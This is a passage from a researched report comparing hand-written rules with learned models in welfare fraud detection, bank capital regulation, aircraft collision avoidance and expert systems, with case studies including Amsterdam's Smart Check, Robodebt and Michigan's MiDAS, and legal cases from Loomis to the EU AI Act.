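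Amsterdam tried to avoid such mistakes from the start. The city used a readable model, an explainable boosting machine called Smart Check, removed age and other sensitive features, and consulted outside experts. The Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry lists the sources of the model's 15 inputs, which included information on housing, income, assets and earlier benefits. An enforcement employee had to confirm each flag before an investigation began.

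Lighthouse Reports found that in the first tests, in 2022, the original model wrongly flagged 17.7 percent of applicants without Dutch nationality and 13.7 percent of those with it. The first rate was about 30 percent higher, a large gap by the city's chosen measure, the false positive share. But Dutch applicants fared worse when measured by the share of flags that were wrong, which was 40 percent for them and 33 percent for non-Dutch applicants.

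The city corrected the model by reweighting its training data, which changes how much each past case counts. For example, if investigators had marked 40 of 100 Western applicants and 60 of 100 non-Western applicants as worth investigating, the city could give the marked Western cases a weight of 1.25 and the marked non-Western cases a weight of 0.83, and swap those weights for the unmarked cases. Marked cases would then make up 50 percent of each group's total weight. The model is then less likely to learn to rely on features that stand in for nationality.

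On the test data, the correction nearly equalised the false positive shares of Western and non-Western applicants, but the gap between the two groups in how often flags were wrong grew substantially. Full-time parents also fared worse than before compared with other applicants, which the city hadn't checked for. The digital rights advocate Hans de Zwart had warned the city that reweighting might not protect people with combinations of characteristics, such as migrant women.

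The city then used the model on nearly 1,600 real applications in 2023. The table shows whom each process was more likely to wrongly flag.

| Process | By nationality | By sex |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch nationals | Women |
| Model before reweighting | Non-Dutch by about 30%; non-Western almost twice as likely as Western | Men by 14% |
| Model after reweighting, on test data | Nearly equal | Men, as before |
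| Model in the 2023 pilot | Dutch nationals | Women by 22% |

The bias had reversed and now ran in the same direction as the caseworkers'. The model was also supposed to reduce the number of investigations and find more real problems among them, and internal tests had suggested that it was 20 percent more accurate than caseworkers. In the pilot, it increased the number of investigations, and its flags were right about as often as the caseworkers'.

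Lighthouse Reports thinks the city set the cut-off too low. Problems were much more common in the training cases than among ordinary applicants, so the model predicted too many. Raising the cut-off would have reduced the number of investigations. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain, and being able to read the model did not explain it.

Chance may account for some of the gap between men and women. If the model wrongly flagged 10 percent of men in the pilot and half of the applicants were women, a gap of 22 percent would be 2.2 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.6, which could easily be due to chance. If it wrongly flagged 20 percent of men, the gap would be about twice its standard error, which is borderline. The project's manager wanted another 12 months of testing, but the city councillor responsible for social affairs stopped the pilot in November 2023 because he could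 not justify using a model that might be biased.

The city then went back to caseworkers, who wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often, according to the city's own analysis. Nobody tried to correct these errors as the city had corrected the model's. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, told reporters that going back to caseworkers was also a decision. According to the Pulitzer Center article, the city has postponed a promised report on bias among its staff several times.

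The city published information about Smart Check but did not keep all of it accurate. The register entry marks the model as out of use, but it still includes the claims that the model judges applications better than staff do and treats most groups more equally. The city wrote those claims before the pilot contradicted them.

### What audits miss without a comparison

| Case | Who chose the proxy or target | Who could see it | What revealed the harm |
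|---|---|---|---|
| DUO profile | DUO's developers, from experience | DUO staff, but not students or their lawyers | Lawyers' records, journalists and then national statistics |
| C4 blocklist | Shutterstock employees wrote the list and Google researchers adopted it | Anyone | Researchers who recovered the deleted pages |
| Health-cost score | The developer | The developer and its customers | Researchers who compared scores with patients' illnesses |
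| Smart Check | The city chose the features and labels, and a computer set the weights | The city, its advisers and later the journalists | The city's tests before and during the pilot |
| Amsterdam's caseworkers | Nobody wrote the criteria down | Nobody | Data the city gathered while testing the model |

DUO used its profile for more than eleven years, while Amsterdam stopped its model within months. Amsterdam found the problem faster because it measured the errors, and an office could also measure the errors of a hand-written rule. But preparing to introduce a model gave the city a reason to measure its caseworkers for the first time.

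The DUO audit compared the actual checks with equal treatment and found that they fell far more heavily on one group, partly because of the profile. It could not show whether the checks were more or less unequal than if staff had chosen students without scores. PwC's findings about staff selection in 2010 suggest that unaided selection might have been just as unequal, or worse. DUO could have found out by withholding the scores from staff in a few randomly chosen regions.

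The other audits have similar gaps. Obermeyer and colleagues showed with new models that changing the target helps, but they didn't compare either version with doctors choosing patients without a score, who might have done better or worse. The C4 audit didn't compare the filter with another way of removing obscene pages.

Amsterdam had such a comparison before its pilot but not during it, because the model then screened every application. If the city had left a random half of the 1,600 applications to caseworkers alone, it could have compared the two processes directly. With about 800 applications in each group, though, it would have detected only fairly large differences.

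## Long records from banking, aviation and expert systems

Some faults appear only after people have worked with a rule or a model for years. Banks have used both fixed weights and their own risk models to calculate how much capital they need. Engineers wrote the collision-avoidance logic in today's airliners by hand and later computed a replacement for it. In the 1980s, companies maintained programs with thousands of hand-written rules. In all three histories, it is hard to isolate the effect of changing the method, because markets, aircraft and computers changed too.

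### Fixed weights for bank capital

A bank's capital is the part of its funding that comes from shareholders, and it absorbs losses before depositors or taxpayers have to. Regulators set a minimum:

capital required = 8% × risk weight × amount lent

Basel I, the first international agreement on bank capital, set a hand-written rule in 1988 that anyone could follow. Regulators sorted assets into groups and gave each group a weight of 0, 10, 20, 50 or 100 percent. An ordinary company loan had a weight of 100 percent, which meant that a bank needed 8 euros of capital for every 100 euros it lent.

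A loan to a risky company requires no more capital than a loan to a safe one. Suppose that, after costs and expected losses, a bank earns 0.80 euros a year on 100 euros lent to the safe company and 2.40 euros on the same amount lent to the risky one. Each loan requires 8 euros of capital, so the return on capital is 10 percent for the safe company and 30 percent for the risky one. A bank that wants a high return will choose the risky company, and will then have too little capital for the risks it has taken.

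German banks did something similar with asset-backed securities, which are bonds repaid from a pool of loans such as mortgages. Efing (2016), in *Arbitraging the Basel securitization framework*, compared securities with the same risk weight and found that banks with little spare capital, unlike those with plenty, systematically picked the ones with the highest yields and the worst-performing loans. This quadrupled the return on the capital they were required to hold. The risk weights depended on credit ratings, so an inflated rating led directly to a capital requirement that was too low. In the 2014 version of the paper, Efing found that banks also tended to buy the securities with the most inflated ratings.

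The Mercatus Center describes a related change in the United States, where regulators lowered the risk weights for the highest-rated slices of securitised loans and raised them for lower-rated slices. The largest banks active in this market then held more of the highest-rated slices and fewer of the lower-rated ones. The regulators presumably wanted banks to hold safer assets, so this shift alone doesn't prove that the banks were gaming the rules. But some slices turned out to be riskier than their ratings suggested.

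### When banks estimate their own risk

Basel II, which Germany introduced in 2007, allowed banks to use their own models in place of the fixed weights. The bank estimates the probability that a company will default within a year, and a formula written by regulators converts that probability into a capital requirement. Roughly, the formula calculates how many such companies would default in a year so bad that it happens once in a thousand years.

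For companies with a 0.06 percent chance of default in a normal year, the formula assumes about 2.3 percent would default in the very bad year. For companies with a 0.53 percent chance, it assumes about 10 percent. The simpler version of the formula also assumes the bank loses 45 percent of each defaulted loan. After some adjustments, mainly for loans that last more than a year, the bank needs 1.9 euros of capital per 100 lent to the first group and 6.1 per 100 lent to the second.

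Those two probabilities come from Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*. German banks reported an average default risk of 0.06 percent for their safest group of loans, but 0.53 percent of those loans defaulted. The table shows all four groups for 2008 to 2012, with the capital required for 100 euros of unsecured lending.

| Default risk the bank reported | Actual defaults, as a multiple of reported risk | Capital based on reported risk | Capital based on actual defaults |
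|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | About 9 | 1.9 | 6.1 |
| 0.1–0.4% | 4.5 | 3.9 | 7.8 |
| 0.4–1.1% | 2.7 | 6.7 | 9.4 |
| Over 1.1% | 1.2 | 13.5 | 14.3 |

If the banks had used actual default rates, they would have needed another 34.7 billion euros of capital for these loans, an increase of 76 percent. The fixed weight would have required 8 euros in every row, which is more than the safest loans needed and much less than the riskiest needed, judged by actual defaults.

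The period included a recession, so the banks might have been unlucky. Behn and colleagues could test this because the change happened in stages. Only 45 of the 1,603 German banks in the study adopted the models, and supervisors approved the models one loan portfolio at a time. For several years, capital depended on the bank's own estimate for some of these banks' loans and on the fixed weight for others, but the banks estimated default risk for both kinds. Many companies had one loan of each kind, from two different banks. Both banks were estimating the same risk, because a company that defaults on one loan normally counts as defaulting on all of them.

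For the same company in the same year, banks reported a default risk 22 to 29 percent lower when the estimate determined how much capital they needed. They also charged an average of 8.8 percent interest on loans under the models, compared with 7.9 percent on other loans, which suggests they knew the loans under the models were not especially safe.

The understatement was greatest for safe borrowers, where it saved the most money. Required capital changes fastest with estimated risk for these borrowers, so slightly lowering an already low estimate saves a lot of capital. Banks that had little spare capital or earned most of their income from lending also reported lower risks than other banks did for the same company.

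Estimates for existing loans stayed much the same when those loans moved to the new system, so staff do not seem to have gone back and lowered them. Supervisors would probably have noticed if they had. The error was larger for loans made in the year after the reform than in the year before, by 0.8 percentage points in 2009 and about 1 point in 2010. One possible reason is that the models partly relied on soft information, such as the quality of a company's management, and bad news about a borrower had become expensive to record. Another is that the bank with the most optimistic model was the most likely to win a company's business, so it would tend to end up with the loans it had misjudged, even if no one intended this. Behn and colleagues think the banks were mostly taking advantage of their discretion, but do not accuse them of fraud.

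The approved models were better than the banks' unapproved models at separating companies that later defaulted from those that did not, but their estimates were consistently too low. A benchmark that measures only how well a model ranks cases, such as the AUC, would not have revealed this. Supervisors required banks to have used each model internally for at least three years before approval, but the estimates did not affect capital requirements during those years, so the banks had little reason to understate them until the models were approved.

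Afterwards, supervisors had hundreds of models to monitor. They checked each model separately, so they had few defaults to learn from, and they could not see the interest rates that might have made them suspicious. Behn and colleagues doubt that models built by the supervisors would have solved the problem, because banks would have adapted to those too. They favour simpler rules that leave banks less discretion. Their study measures how the models failed, but not how much harm the fixed weights had done by steering banks towards riskier companies. Banks that adopted the models also increased their lending by about 9 percent relative to other banks, and the study does not assess the benefits of that increase. Much of the risk may have moved from the choice of loans to the estimates that banks reported.

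### Bank capital rules in 2026

The latest international rules, the final part of Basel III, keep the models but limit what banks can gain from them. They set a minimum for the default risk a bank can report and an "output floor" for its total risk-weighted assets. According to Forvis Mazars' *Basel III*, the total under a bank's models can't fall below 72.5 percent of the total under standard weights. For a bank that held only loans from the top row of the table, with a standard weight of 100 percent, the floor would raise the capital requirement from 1.9 to 5.8 euros per 100 lent, close to the 6.1 that actual defaults would have justified. But because the floor applies to the bank's total, a bank with enough high-weighted loans could still understate the risk of its other loans.

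By the end of September 2025, the floor was in effect in about 80 percent of the 27 jurisdictions that belong to the Basel Committee, which writes the international standards. The EU's version took effect in January 2025, according to Regnology's *Basel III finalization Basel IV*, and FIN reports that most of the British version will follow in January 2027.

The United States plans to go further and remove banks' own models from the credit risk calculation. The Federal Reserve's *Proposals to Modernize the Regulatory Capital Framework* (2026), published with two other regulators in March, would give the largest banks a single set of standard weights that vary with the size of a mortgage relative to the property's value, a consumer's repayment history and a company's creditworthiness. Banks could still use models for the risk of losses from trading. Schroeder (2026), in *Fed set to finalize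 ‘Basel’ bank capital rules by end of year*, reports that the Federal Reserve's head of supervision expected the board to approve the final rules in December. Gayed (2026), in *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital*, gives the date of the vote as 10 December.

The more detailed weights should reduce the variation in risk within each category, so banks would gain less by picking the riskiest loans in it. But somebody still has to assess each company's creditworthiness, and if the bank does this, it will have an incentive to be generous. Replacing models with rules also doesn't necessarily make banks hold more capital. Forvis Mazars expects the American package to lower the largest banks' core capital requirements by 4.8 percent. For other banks, the proposal would cut the standard weight for company loans from 100 to 95 percent.

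### Collision avoidance written by hand

Aviation shows what else can go wrong with rules over a long period, because pilots have nothing to gain by fooling a collision alarm. Airliners carry a system called TCAS II that tracks nearby aircraft and instructs the pilot to climb or descend if one comes too close. Engineers wrote its logic by hand and adjusted it over many years.

The system's central rule estimates the time until the two aircraft meet by dividing the distance between them by their closing speed. At 9 nautical miles and a closing speed of 1,000 knots, they have about 32 seconds. The system issues an instruction if the time falls below a threshold of 15 to 35 seconds, depending on altitude, and the aircraft are also likely to be too close vertically. It compares the separation that a climb and a descent would produce, picks one and coordinates with the other aircraft so that they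 don't both go the same way. Other rules determine when to strengthen, weaken or reverse the instruction.

Airlines had used TCAS II for about a decade before two serious flaws became clear. One was the wording of the instruction "adjust vertical speed, adjust", which meant that pilots should climb or descend more slowly. Some pilots did the opposite, and a later version replaced the instruction with "level off, level off".

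The other flaw was in the rules for reversing an instruction. In July 2002, a Russian airliner and a cargo jet were on course to collide over Überlingen in southern Germany. TCAS II instructed the airliner's crew to climb and the cargo jet's crew to descend. But an air traffic controller, who did not know about the TCAS instructions, had told the airliner's crew to descend, and they obeyed him. Both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board.

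TCAS II could reverse its instructions when one aircraft didn't comply, but it could fail to do so if both aircraft were climbing or descending together and stayed within about 100 feet of each other vertically. International guidance for pilots had also been unclear about what to do when a controller contradicted the system. Each set of rules made sense if everyone else did what its writers expected.

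European specialists had proposed a correction to the reversal logic before the accident. The new standard, version 7.1, came out in 2008, but Europe did not require it on all affected aircraft until December 2015. Engineers could read the faulty condition and knew how to fix it, but getting the fix into every aircraft took more than ten years.

### Collision avoidance computed from a model

ACAS X is the intended successor to TCAS II. Mykel Kochenderfer and colleagues at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory developed its method for the American aviation regulator. Instead of writing a rule for each situation, the developers describe how aircraft and pilots are likely to behave and how bad each outcome would be. A computer then works out what to do:

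1. Divide the possible situations into a grid, by the vertical distance between the aircraft, how fast each is climbing or descending, the time left until they are close horizontally, and any instruction already in force.
2. For each situation and each possible instruction, estimate the probability of every situation that could follow one second later. Include the chance that the pilot reacts late or not at all.
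3. Give a near-collision a very high cost, and give alerts and reversals small ones.
4. Start at the moment when the aircraft are closest and work backwards one second at a time. For each situation, choose the instruction with the lowest total expected cost and store it in a table.

In symbols, if V is the lowest expected cost from a situation s with t seconds left, and c is the immediate cost of an action a, then

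V(s, t) = the minimum over a of [c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′, t − 1)]

where the sum runs over every situation s′ that could come next.

Suppose a near-collision carries a penalty of 10,000 and an alert a penalty of 1. If an alert now would leave a 0.02 percent chance of a near-collision, its expected penalty is 1 + 2 = 3. If the system waits a second, the expected penalty will be 0.1 if the aircraft start to separate and 12 if they keep converging. With a 10 percent chance that they keep converging, the expected penalty for waiting is 0.09 + 1.2 ≈ 1.3, so the table entry is to wait. With a 40 percent chance, it is about 4.9, so the system should alert at once.

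ACAS X can reduce both needless alerts and late ones. Lowering the time thresholds in TCAS II would prevent some needless alerts but leave pilots less time in a real emergency. Using its computed table, ACAS X can delay alerts in situations that usually resolve themselves, such as when a climbing aircraft is about to level off safely below another, and alert earlier in situations that don't. In simulations based on radar records of American air traffic, Kochenderfer and colleagues found that the computed logic resulted in a lower risk of collision and fewer alerts than TCAS II.

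These results depend on how well the simulations represent real encounters, and TCAS II has a far longer record in actual flight. An encounter that the developers did not think to model could be missing from both the calculation and the test. In that sense, some of the risk moves from the rules to the model and the costs. The developers also had to adjust the costs repeatedly when the system gave advice in simulations that pilots would find unhelpful or confusing.

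ACAS X falls between hand-written rules and learned models. People set the penalties for bad outcomes and describe how pilots respond, radar records supply the typical encounters, and a computer calculates what to advise. The finished table is too large for anyone to read through, but its developers can explain the penalties, and anyone with access can look up what the system would do in a given situation. A computer can also check the whole table. In 2015, Jean-Baptiste Jeannin and colleagues worked out mathematically which instructions would be safe in each situation and found cases where a version of ACAS X gave different advice. The developers could then fix the model or the penalties and recompute every entry, while TCAS II's developers had to work out by hand how changing one condition would affect the others.

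### A program that matched the specialists

Expert systems, the leading form of commercial AI in the 1980s, were programs built from if-then rules supplied by specialists. One of the best known was MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe and colleagues developed at Stanford in the 1970s to choose antibiotics for serious infections. It had about 500 rules, each with a weight that a specialist chose. For example, if a stained sample showed round, gram-positive bacteria growing in chains, one rule added evidence, weighted 0.7, that they were streptococci.

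In 1979, Victor Yu and colleagues published a blinded test of MYCIN. For each of ten patients with meningitis, they collected ten treatment plans: one from MYCIN, five from Stanford specialists, two from less experienced doctors, one from a medical student, and the treatment the patient had actually received. Eight outside specialists judged whether each plan was acceptable, without knowing that one came from a computer. They approved MYCIN's plans in 52 of 80 ratings, or 65 percent. Each Stanford specialist's plans received between 34 and 50 approvals, and the medical student's received 24.

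The result is good evidence that a hand-written rule base could perform at about the level of the experts, though with so few patients, a lead of two ratings over the best specialist means little. As with unit weighting, the exact weights didn't matter much. When William Clancey and Greg Cooper rounded them, MYCIN's recommendations mostly stayed the same until the rounding became very coarse.

A British study from the same decade more directly compared weights from experts with weights from data. David Leaper and colleagues in Leeds had a program that diagnosed sudden abdominal pain from how often each symptom occurred with each disease. When they used frequencies counted from 600 earlier patients, the program was right about nine times in ten. When they used doctors' estimates of the frequencies, it was right about eight times in ten, roughly as often as the doctors were. The program's structure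 and the symptoms were the same in both cases, so the difference in accuracy came from the source of the frequencies.

No hospital adopted MYCIN for routine use. Routine use would have raised problems that a test on ten written cases could not measure. A doctor had to answer questions at a terminal, often for half an hour, because patient records were not on computers. The program ran on a large research machine that ordinary hospitals did not have, and it covered only a few kinds of infection. It was unclear who would be legally responsible for a harmful recommendation. Specialists would have had to revise the rules as new drugs appeared and bacteria became resistant to old ones.

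### The upkeep of XCON

XCON, originally called R1, was one expert system that did go into daily use. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University wrote it for the computer manufacturer Digital Equipment Corporation, which began using it in 1980. Customers ordered computers made up of many separate parts, and XCON checked that each order was complete and worked out how to fit the parts together. Before it went into use, experts checked its work on 50 orders and found about a dozen errors, which the developers corrected.

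XCON had roughly 750 rules at that point. By the end of 1983 it had about 3,300, and in 1987 Elliot Soloway, Judith Bachant and Keith Jensen put the number at about 6,200. Around half of them changed every year, which is about 12 rules every working day. Digital kept introducing new products, and staff kept wanting the program to do new things.

Adding a rule also became harder as the rule base grew. When several rules applied, the software chose between them partly by how specific their conditions were. A new, more specific rule could therefore take precedence over an older one in orders that the new rule's author had never considered. A set of 750 rules contains about 281,000 pairs, and a set of 6,200 contains about 19 million. Most pairs never applied to the same order, but a developer had to know which ones did. Each rule was still easy to read, but its effect depended on the others.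 Digital eventually developed a stricter method of organising the rules and rewrote XCON to follow it.

Digital estimated that its configuration systems saved it tens of millions of dollars a year, which could pay for a good deal of maintenance. People could also write rules for a new product from its engineering specifications before anyone had ordered it, when a learned model would have had no past orders to learn from. Similarly, a benefits office could write rules for a change in the law that takes effect next month, before there are any cases to learn from.

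Learned models also need maintenance, but much of it is collecting new outcomes and refitting the model. When a hand-written rule becomes wrong, someone has to notice and decide what to replace it with. Language models that write rules, like those in CLIPPER, could reduce the effort of rewriting, provided someone checks how the new rules interact with the old ones.

Short rules avoid most of these interactions, but a rule's effects can still change without anyone editing the rule. This happened with DUO's profile when the mix of students who received the grant changed.

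## Inquiries, court cases and law

One argument for hand-written rules is that when officials write a rule, a court or an inquiry can read it, find out who approved it and decide whether it was lawful. Scandals in Australia and Michigan test that argument, because hand-written rules caused the harm in both.

### How Robodebt created false debts

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government used a scheme now known as Robodebt to recover benefits it believed it had overpaid. People on benefits declared their income every fortnight, and the law based each payment on what they had earned in that fortnight. The tax office's records showed only the total that each employer had paid them, often for a whole year. If the two records differed and the recipient didn't explain why, a computer divided the employer's total evenly across the fortnights.

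Suppose a single person earns 1,600 Australian dollars in each of 13 fortnights, then loses the job and claims benefits for 13 fortnights with no income. The employer reports 20,800 dollars for the year, and averaging assigns 800 dollars to each of the 26 fortnights. Under the September 2017 income test that YourLifeChoices published, the first 104 dollars don't affect the payment. It then falls by 50 cents per dollar up to 254 dollars and by 60 cents per dollar above that. An income of 800 dollars therefore reduces it by

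0.5 × (254 − 104) + 0.6 × (800 − 254) = 402.60 dollars

| Per fortnight | While working | While on benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Actual income | 1,600 | 0 |
| Income after averaging | 800 | 800 |
| Benefit received | None claimed | 538.80 |
| Benefit due after averaging | – | 136.20 |

The person owes nothing, but over 13 fortnights the false debt comes to 5,233.80 dollars, and Robodebt could add a 10 percent penalty. If the employer had reported the dates of the job correctly, averaging over those 13 fortnights would have given the right answer, but employers only had to report the financial year.

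Deanna Amato, whose court case helped end the scheme, had worked full-time for half a year and then claimed a student payment. Uneven income like hers was common. Peter Whiteford, who analysed government data for the official inquiry, wrote on the blog Austaxpolicy that only about 5 percent of people with earnings on the main unemployment benefit had a stable income over the year. Among young people on benefits, the figure was below 3 percent. Checking these data before the launch would have shown that averaging rarely fitted the people it was meant for.

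### What the Royal Commission found

A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with the power to compel evidence, reported on Robodebt in July 2023. Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints its overview, which traces the legal warnings to 2014. That year, lawyers at the social services department advised that averaging might conflict with a law based on actual fortnightly income. A briefing to ministers in February 2015 repeated that the scheme would need new legislation. A few weeks later, officials prepared a Cabinet proposal that left out averaging and stated that no legislation was necessary.

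Before Robodebt, mismatched records were only a reason to open a file. Officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year, chosen because an overpayment looked likely. If the recipient couldn't explain the difference, officers asked employers for detailed pay records. Robodebt removed most of that work. From September 2016 the department sent 20,000 notices a week, and recipients had to disprove the debt themselves.

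Some people had to account for pay from five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for six months. Staff left the compliance team's phone number off the letters so that people would reply online. In pilots, only about 40 percent of people had made contact. By late January 2017, the department had raised debts based on averaging against 99,404 people, 76 percent of those who had gone through the online system.

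Outsiders found the fault in Robodebt quickly. Within four months of the full launch, newspapers were reporting debts that were demonstrably wrong, and the Australian Council of Social Service had explained to the minister why averaging produced them. A person who still had their payslips could check the arithmetic. Establishing the discrimination in the DUO profile took more than a decade, partly because it required national statistics. Robodebt's readable rule helped people find the error, but the scheme continued for almost three more years.

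Officials who read the rules also disagreed about whether they were lawful. According to the overview in Tasmanian Times, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates government agencies, examined the business rules in 2017 and found that they "accurately capture[d] the legislative and policy requirements". He had received new internal advice that supported averaging, and when he pressed for the 2014 advice, officials gave it to him along with a false explanation of why it no longer applied. Ministers then cited his report as proof that the scheme was lawful.

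Members of the appeals tribunal set aside individual debts because averaging could not prove them. The tribunal did not publish these decisions, and the department corrected those cases but kept using averaging. In August 2018 a law firm's draft advice concluded that averaging was not permissible, but nobody acted on it. The government stopped raising debts by averaging alone in November 2019, after the Solicitor-General advised against it and shortly before settling Amato's case.

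The law required evidence of actual income, so a learned model's estimate for each fortnight could not have proved a debt either. A model might have been a better way to choose which files to investigate.

### Who answered for it

The government refunded 746 million dollars to about 381,000 people and cancelled debts of 1.75 billion dollars. A class action led to further payments of about 112 million dollars in 2022. The Royal Commission then uncovered evidence that had not been considered in the first settlement, and the Federal Court approved another 475 million dollars in compensation on 23 June 2026. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) reports about 125,000 registered claimants, which works out to an average of about 3,800 dollars each.

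According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, updated in October 2026, the lawyers running the settlement are expected to make fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027. People who chose an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028. Robodebt has cost the government more than 2.4 billion dollars, according to SBS News. The budget package that contained it was supposed to save 1.7 billion.

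Few individuals have faced consequences. The Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which found that two had engaged in serious corrupt conduct and the other four had not. One of the two had misled another department while officials prepared the Cabinet proposal, and the other had misled the Ombudsman. The anti-corruption commission referred neither for prosecution, because it lacked enough admissible evidence. The written rule made it fairly easy to show that the debts were unlawful. But investigators established personal responsibility from documents and testimony about what officials had told each other, and they could have sought the same kind of evidence if a learned model had calculated the debts.

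A government can also change the law to fit a rule. Until December 2020, the same agency divided pay across fortnights by another method, income apportionment, which a Parliament of Australia bill summary also describes as unlawful. Parliament has since retrospectively validated the old debts. According to Services Australia's *Information about income apportionment*, people with affected debts from as far back as 2003 can apply for up to 600 dollars.

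iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes the Commission's description of Robodebt as an "extremely rigid" system of business rules. Among its 57 recommendations, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) asked the government to consider a single legal framework for all automated decisions. Agencies would publish their business rules as well as their algorithms, explain them in plain language and give people a clear way to seek review. Another body would audit the systems for fairness. Because many of these safeguards were still missing from the law in 2026, the member of parliament Kate Chaney (2026) put forward a bill to add them.

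### MiDAS and automatic findings of fraud

Michigan's unemployment agency automated fraud accusations as well as debts. Its system, MiDAS, began operating in October 2013 and compared claims with employers' records. According to an opinion of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, the system spread a quarter's income over every week of the quarter. This calculation was much like Robodebt's. Someone who earned $1,000 a week for six weeks and then lost the job would seem to have earned about $460 in each of the next seven weeks.

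When the records disagreed, MiDAS sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire and allowed ten days for a reply. Certain answers triggered a finding of fraud, and the judge in *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, 2020) wrote that the agency's logic trees also "mandated a finding of fraud" when someone failed to respond. The agency could then seize the person's tax refunds and part of their wages. Fraud requires intent, and an unanswered letter is little evidence of intent. The agency had programmed the logic trees itself (2023 appeal ruling, FindLaw), so they were hand-written rules.

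MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases of fraud between late 2013 and mid-2015. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that 93 percent of the findings the state re-examined were wrong. Robert Charette's later figures, published in *IEEE Spectrum* in 2018, put the error rate at 85 percent for 40,195 fully automated findings and 44 percent for 22,589 findings in which staff had some part. Staff may have handled different kinds of cases, so their involvement may not explain the whole gap.

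In the invented city from the start of the report, 80 percent of flags were wrong, close to MiDAS's rate. But a flag there only led someone to look at a claim. MiDAS could go from a flag to a penalty without anyone investigating, so a similar error rate did far more harm. The main failure in both scandals was treating a weak signal as proof. The department behind Robodebt had used averaging before, in limited circumstances and often with the recipient's agreement, without a comparable disaster.

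Since August 2015, Michigan's staff have investigated and decided every fraud case. The state agreed to broad reforms in 2017, and Bridge Michigan reports that the state hired a contractor to replace MiDAS. *Mich. Staffers Not Liable For Unemployment Fraud Error* (Ferguson, 2023) reports that a divided appeals court sharply criticised the system but ruled that the agency's leaders did not have to face a jury in a case brought by claimants.

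### Loomis and the different kinds of opacity

In 2013, police in La Crosse, Wisconsin, arrested Eric Loomis in connection with a drive-by shooting, and he pleaded guilty to fleeing an officer and using a car without its owner's consent. The judge who sentenced him to six years in prison referred to a COMPAS report that rated him a high risk. Loomis could not see the formula behind the score because its developer treated the weights as a trade secret, and he argued that this prevented him from challenging the score's accuracy.

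In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence. It reasoned that Loomis could check the answers and criminal record behind the score, and that the judge had other grounds for the sentence. The court allowed judges to keep using COMPAS as long as the score did not decide the sentence and each report warned them about the tool's secrecy and other limits. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

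Checking the inputs is much weaker than checking the formula. A defendant could notice that the report listed one arrest too many, but not that the formula gave each arrest too much weight. A judge who reads a warning also doesn't learn from it how far to adjust the score. Wisconsin Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote separately that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS had been a significant problem. The court had nevertheless refused the developer's request to submit a brief.

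In 2017, a federal judge in Texas was less accepting of secrecy. Houston's school district rated teachers with a company's secret formula and could dismiss those who scored badly. The judge let the teachers' due process claim go to trial because they had no meaningful way to verify their scores, and the district settled.

COMPAS was opaque because its owner kept it secret, whereas Rotterdam's fraud model was too complex to follow even for journalists who had the code. Governments also keep rules secret. In 2020 a court in The Hague struck down the legislation behind SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud. The government maintained that SyRI was fairly simple but would not disclose the risk model, so the court could not check that claim.

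Officials can also fail to examine information they already have. Robodebt's managers had the rules, the legal advice and the tribunal decisions, so a change of method would not have given them any missing information.

Replacing a complex model with a short hand-written rule makes the procedure easier to follow, but it doesn't oblige anyone to publish the rule. Publication would have helped Loomis whether people or data had set the weights. If officials don't want to know about a problem, someone outside the agency needs the power to make them answer, as the Federal Court eventually did in Australia.

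### Griggs and criteria that people chose

American discrimination law dealt with hand-written criteria long before employers used learned models. Until 1965, the Duke Power Company let Black employees at its plant in Draper, North Carolina, work only in the labour department, where the best-paid job paid less than the worst-paid job in any other department. The company already required a high school diploma for most other departments. On the day the Civil Rights Act's ban on job discrimination took effect, it added two general ability tests for new employees who wanted to work in those departments.

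In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court noted that 34 percent of white men in the state had finished high school, compared with 12 percent of Black men. It also cited a case in which 58 percent of white candidates and 6 percent of Black candidates had passed a set of tests that included the two Duke Power used. The ratios of the Black rate to the white rate are 0.35 and 0.10, far below the four-fifths threshold that federal agencies later adopted.

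In Griggs v. Duke Power Co. (1971), the US Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the Black employees, although the lower courts had found no intent to discriminate when the company adopted its diploma and test requirements. Duke Power had not studied whether either requirement predicted job performance, and employees without diplomas were doing well in jobs that now required one. Everyone could read the criteria and knew who had imposed them, which made the case easier to bring but was no defence. An employer who replaces a model with rules today is subject to the same law.

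The federal government has largely stopped enforcing disparate-impact law. An executive order in April 2025 directed agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission then told its staff to close such complaints by the end of September, and in December the Justice Department removed the doctrine from its rules for organisations that receive federal funds. Workers can still sue, because Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991, and many states have their own laws. But a rejected applicant who sues alone has to obtain the employer's records and pay for the statistical analysis.

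### Where the EU AI Act draws its line

The EU's AI Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that has some autonomy and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions or decisions. Almost any program turns inputs into outputs, so the definition depends on the word "infers", and the Act's introductory text excludes systems that only carry out rules people have written. The European Commission issued non-binding guidelines in 2025 to help people apply this distinction.

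The guidelines count both machine learning and expert systems as inference. They exclude basic data processing and some simple prediction methods. One passage seems to exclude certain uses of linear and logistic regression, even though it states that these methods can infer. The status of many ordinary risk scores is therefore unclear. The table applies the guidelines to procedures from earlier sections, as if European offices used all of those procedures.

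| Procedure | Who set the criteria and weights | Would it be an AI system? |
|---|---|---|
| DUO's risk profile | Staff | Probably not |
| Robodebt's averaging | Staff | Probably not |
| MYCIN's 500 medical rules | Specialists | Probably |
| Jung and colleagues' two-factor bail score | Researchers chose the factors, regression set the points | Unclear |
| Rules from CLIPPER | A language model and data | Probably |
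| Amsterdam's Smart Check | The city chose the features, a computer set the weights | Yes |

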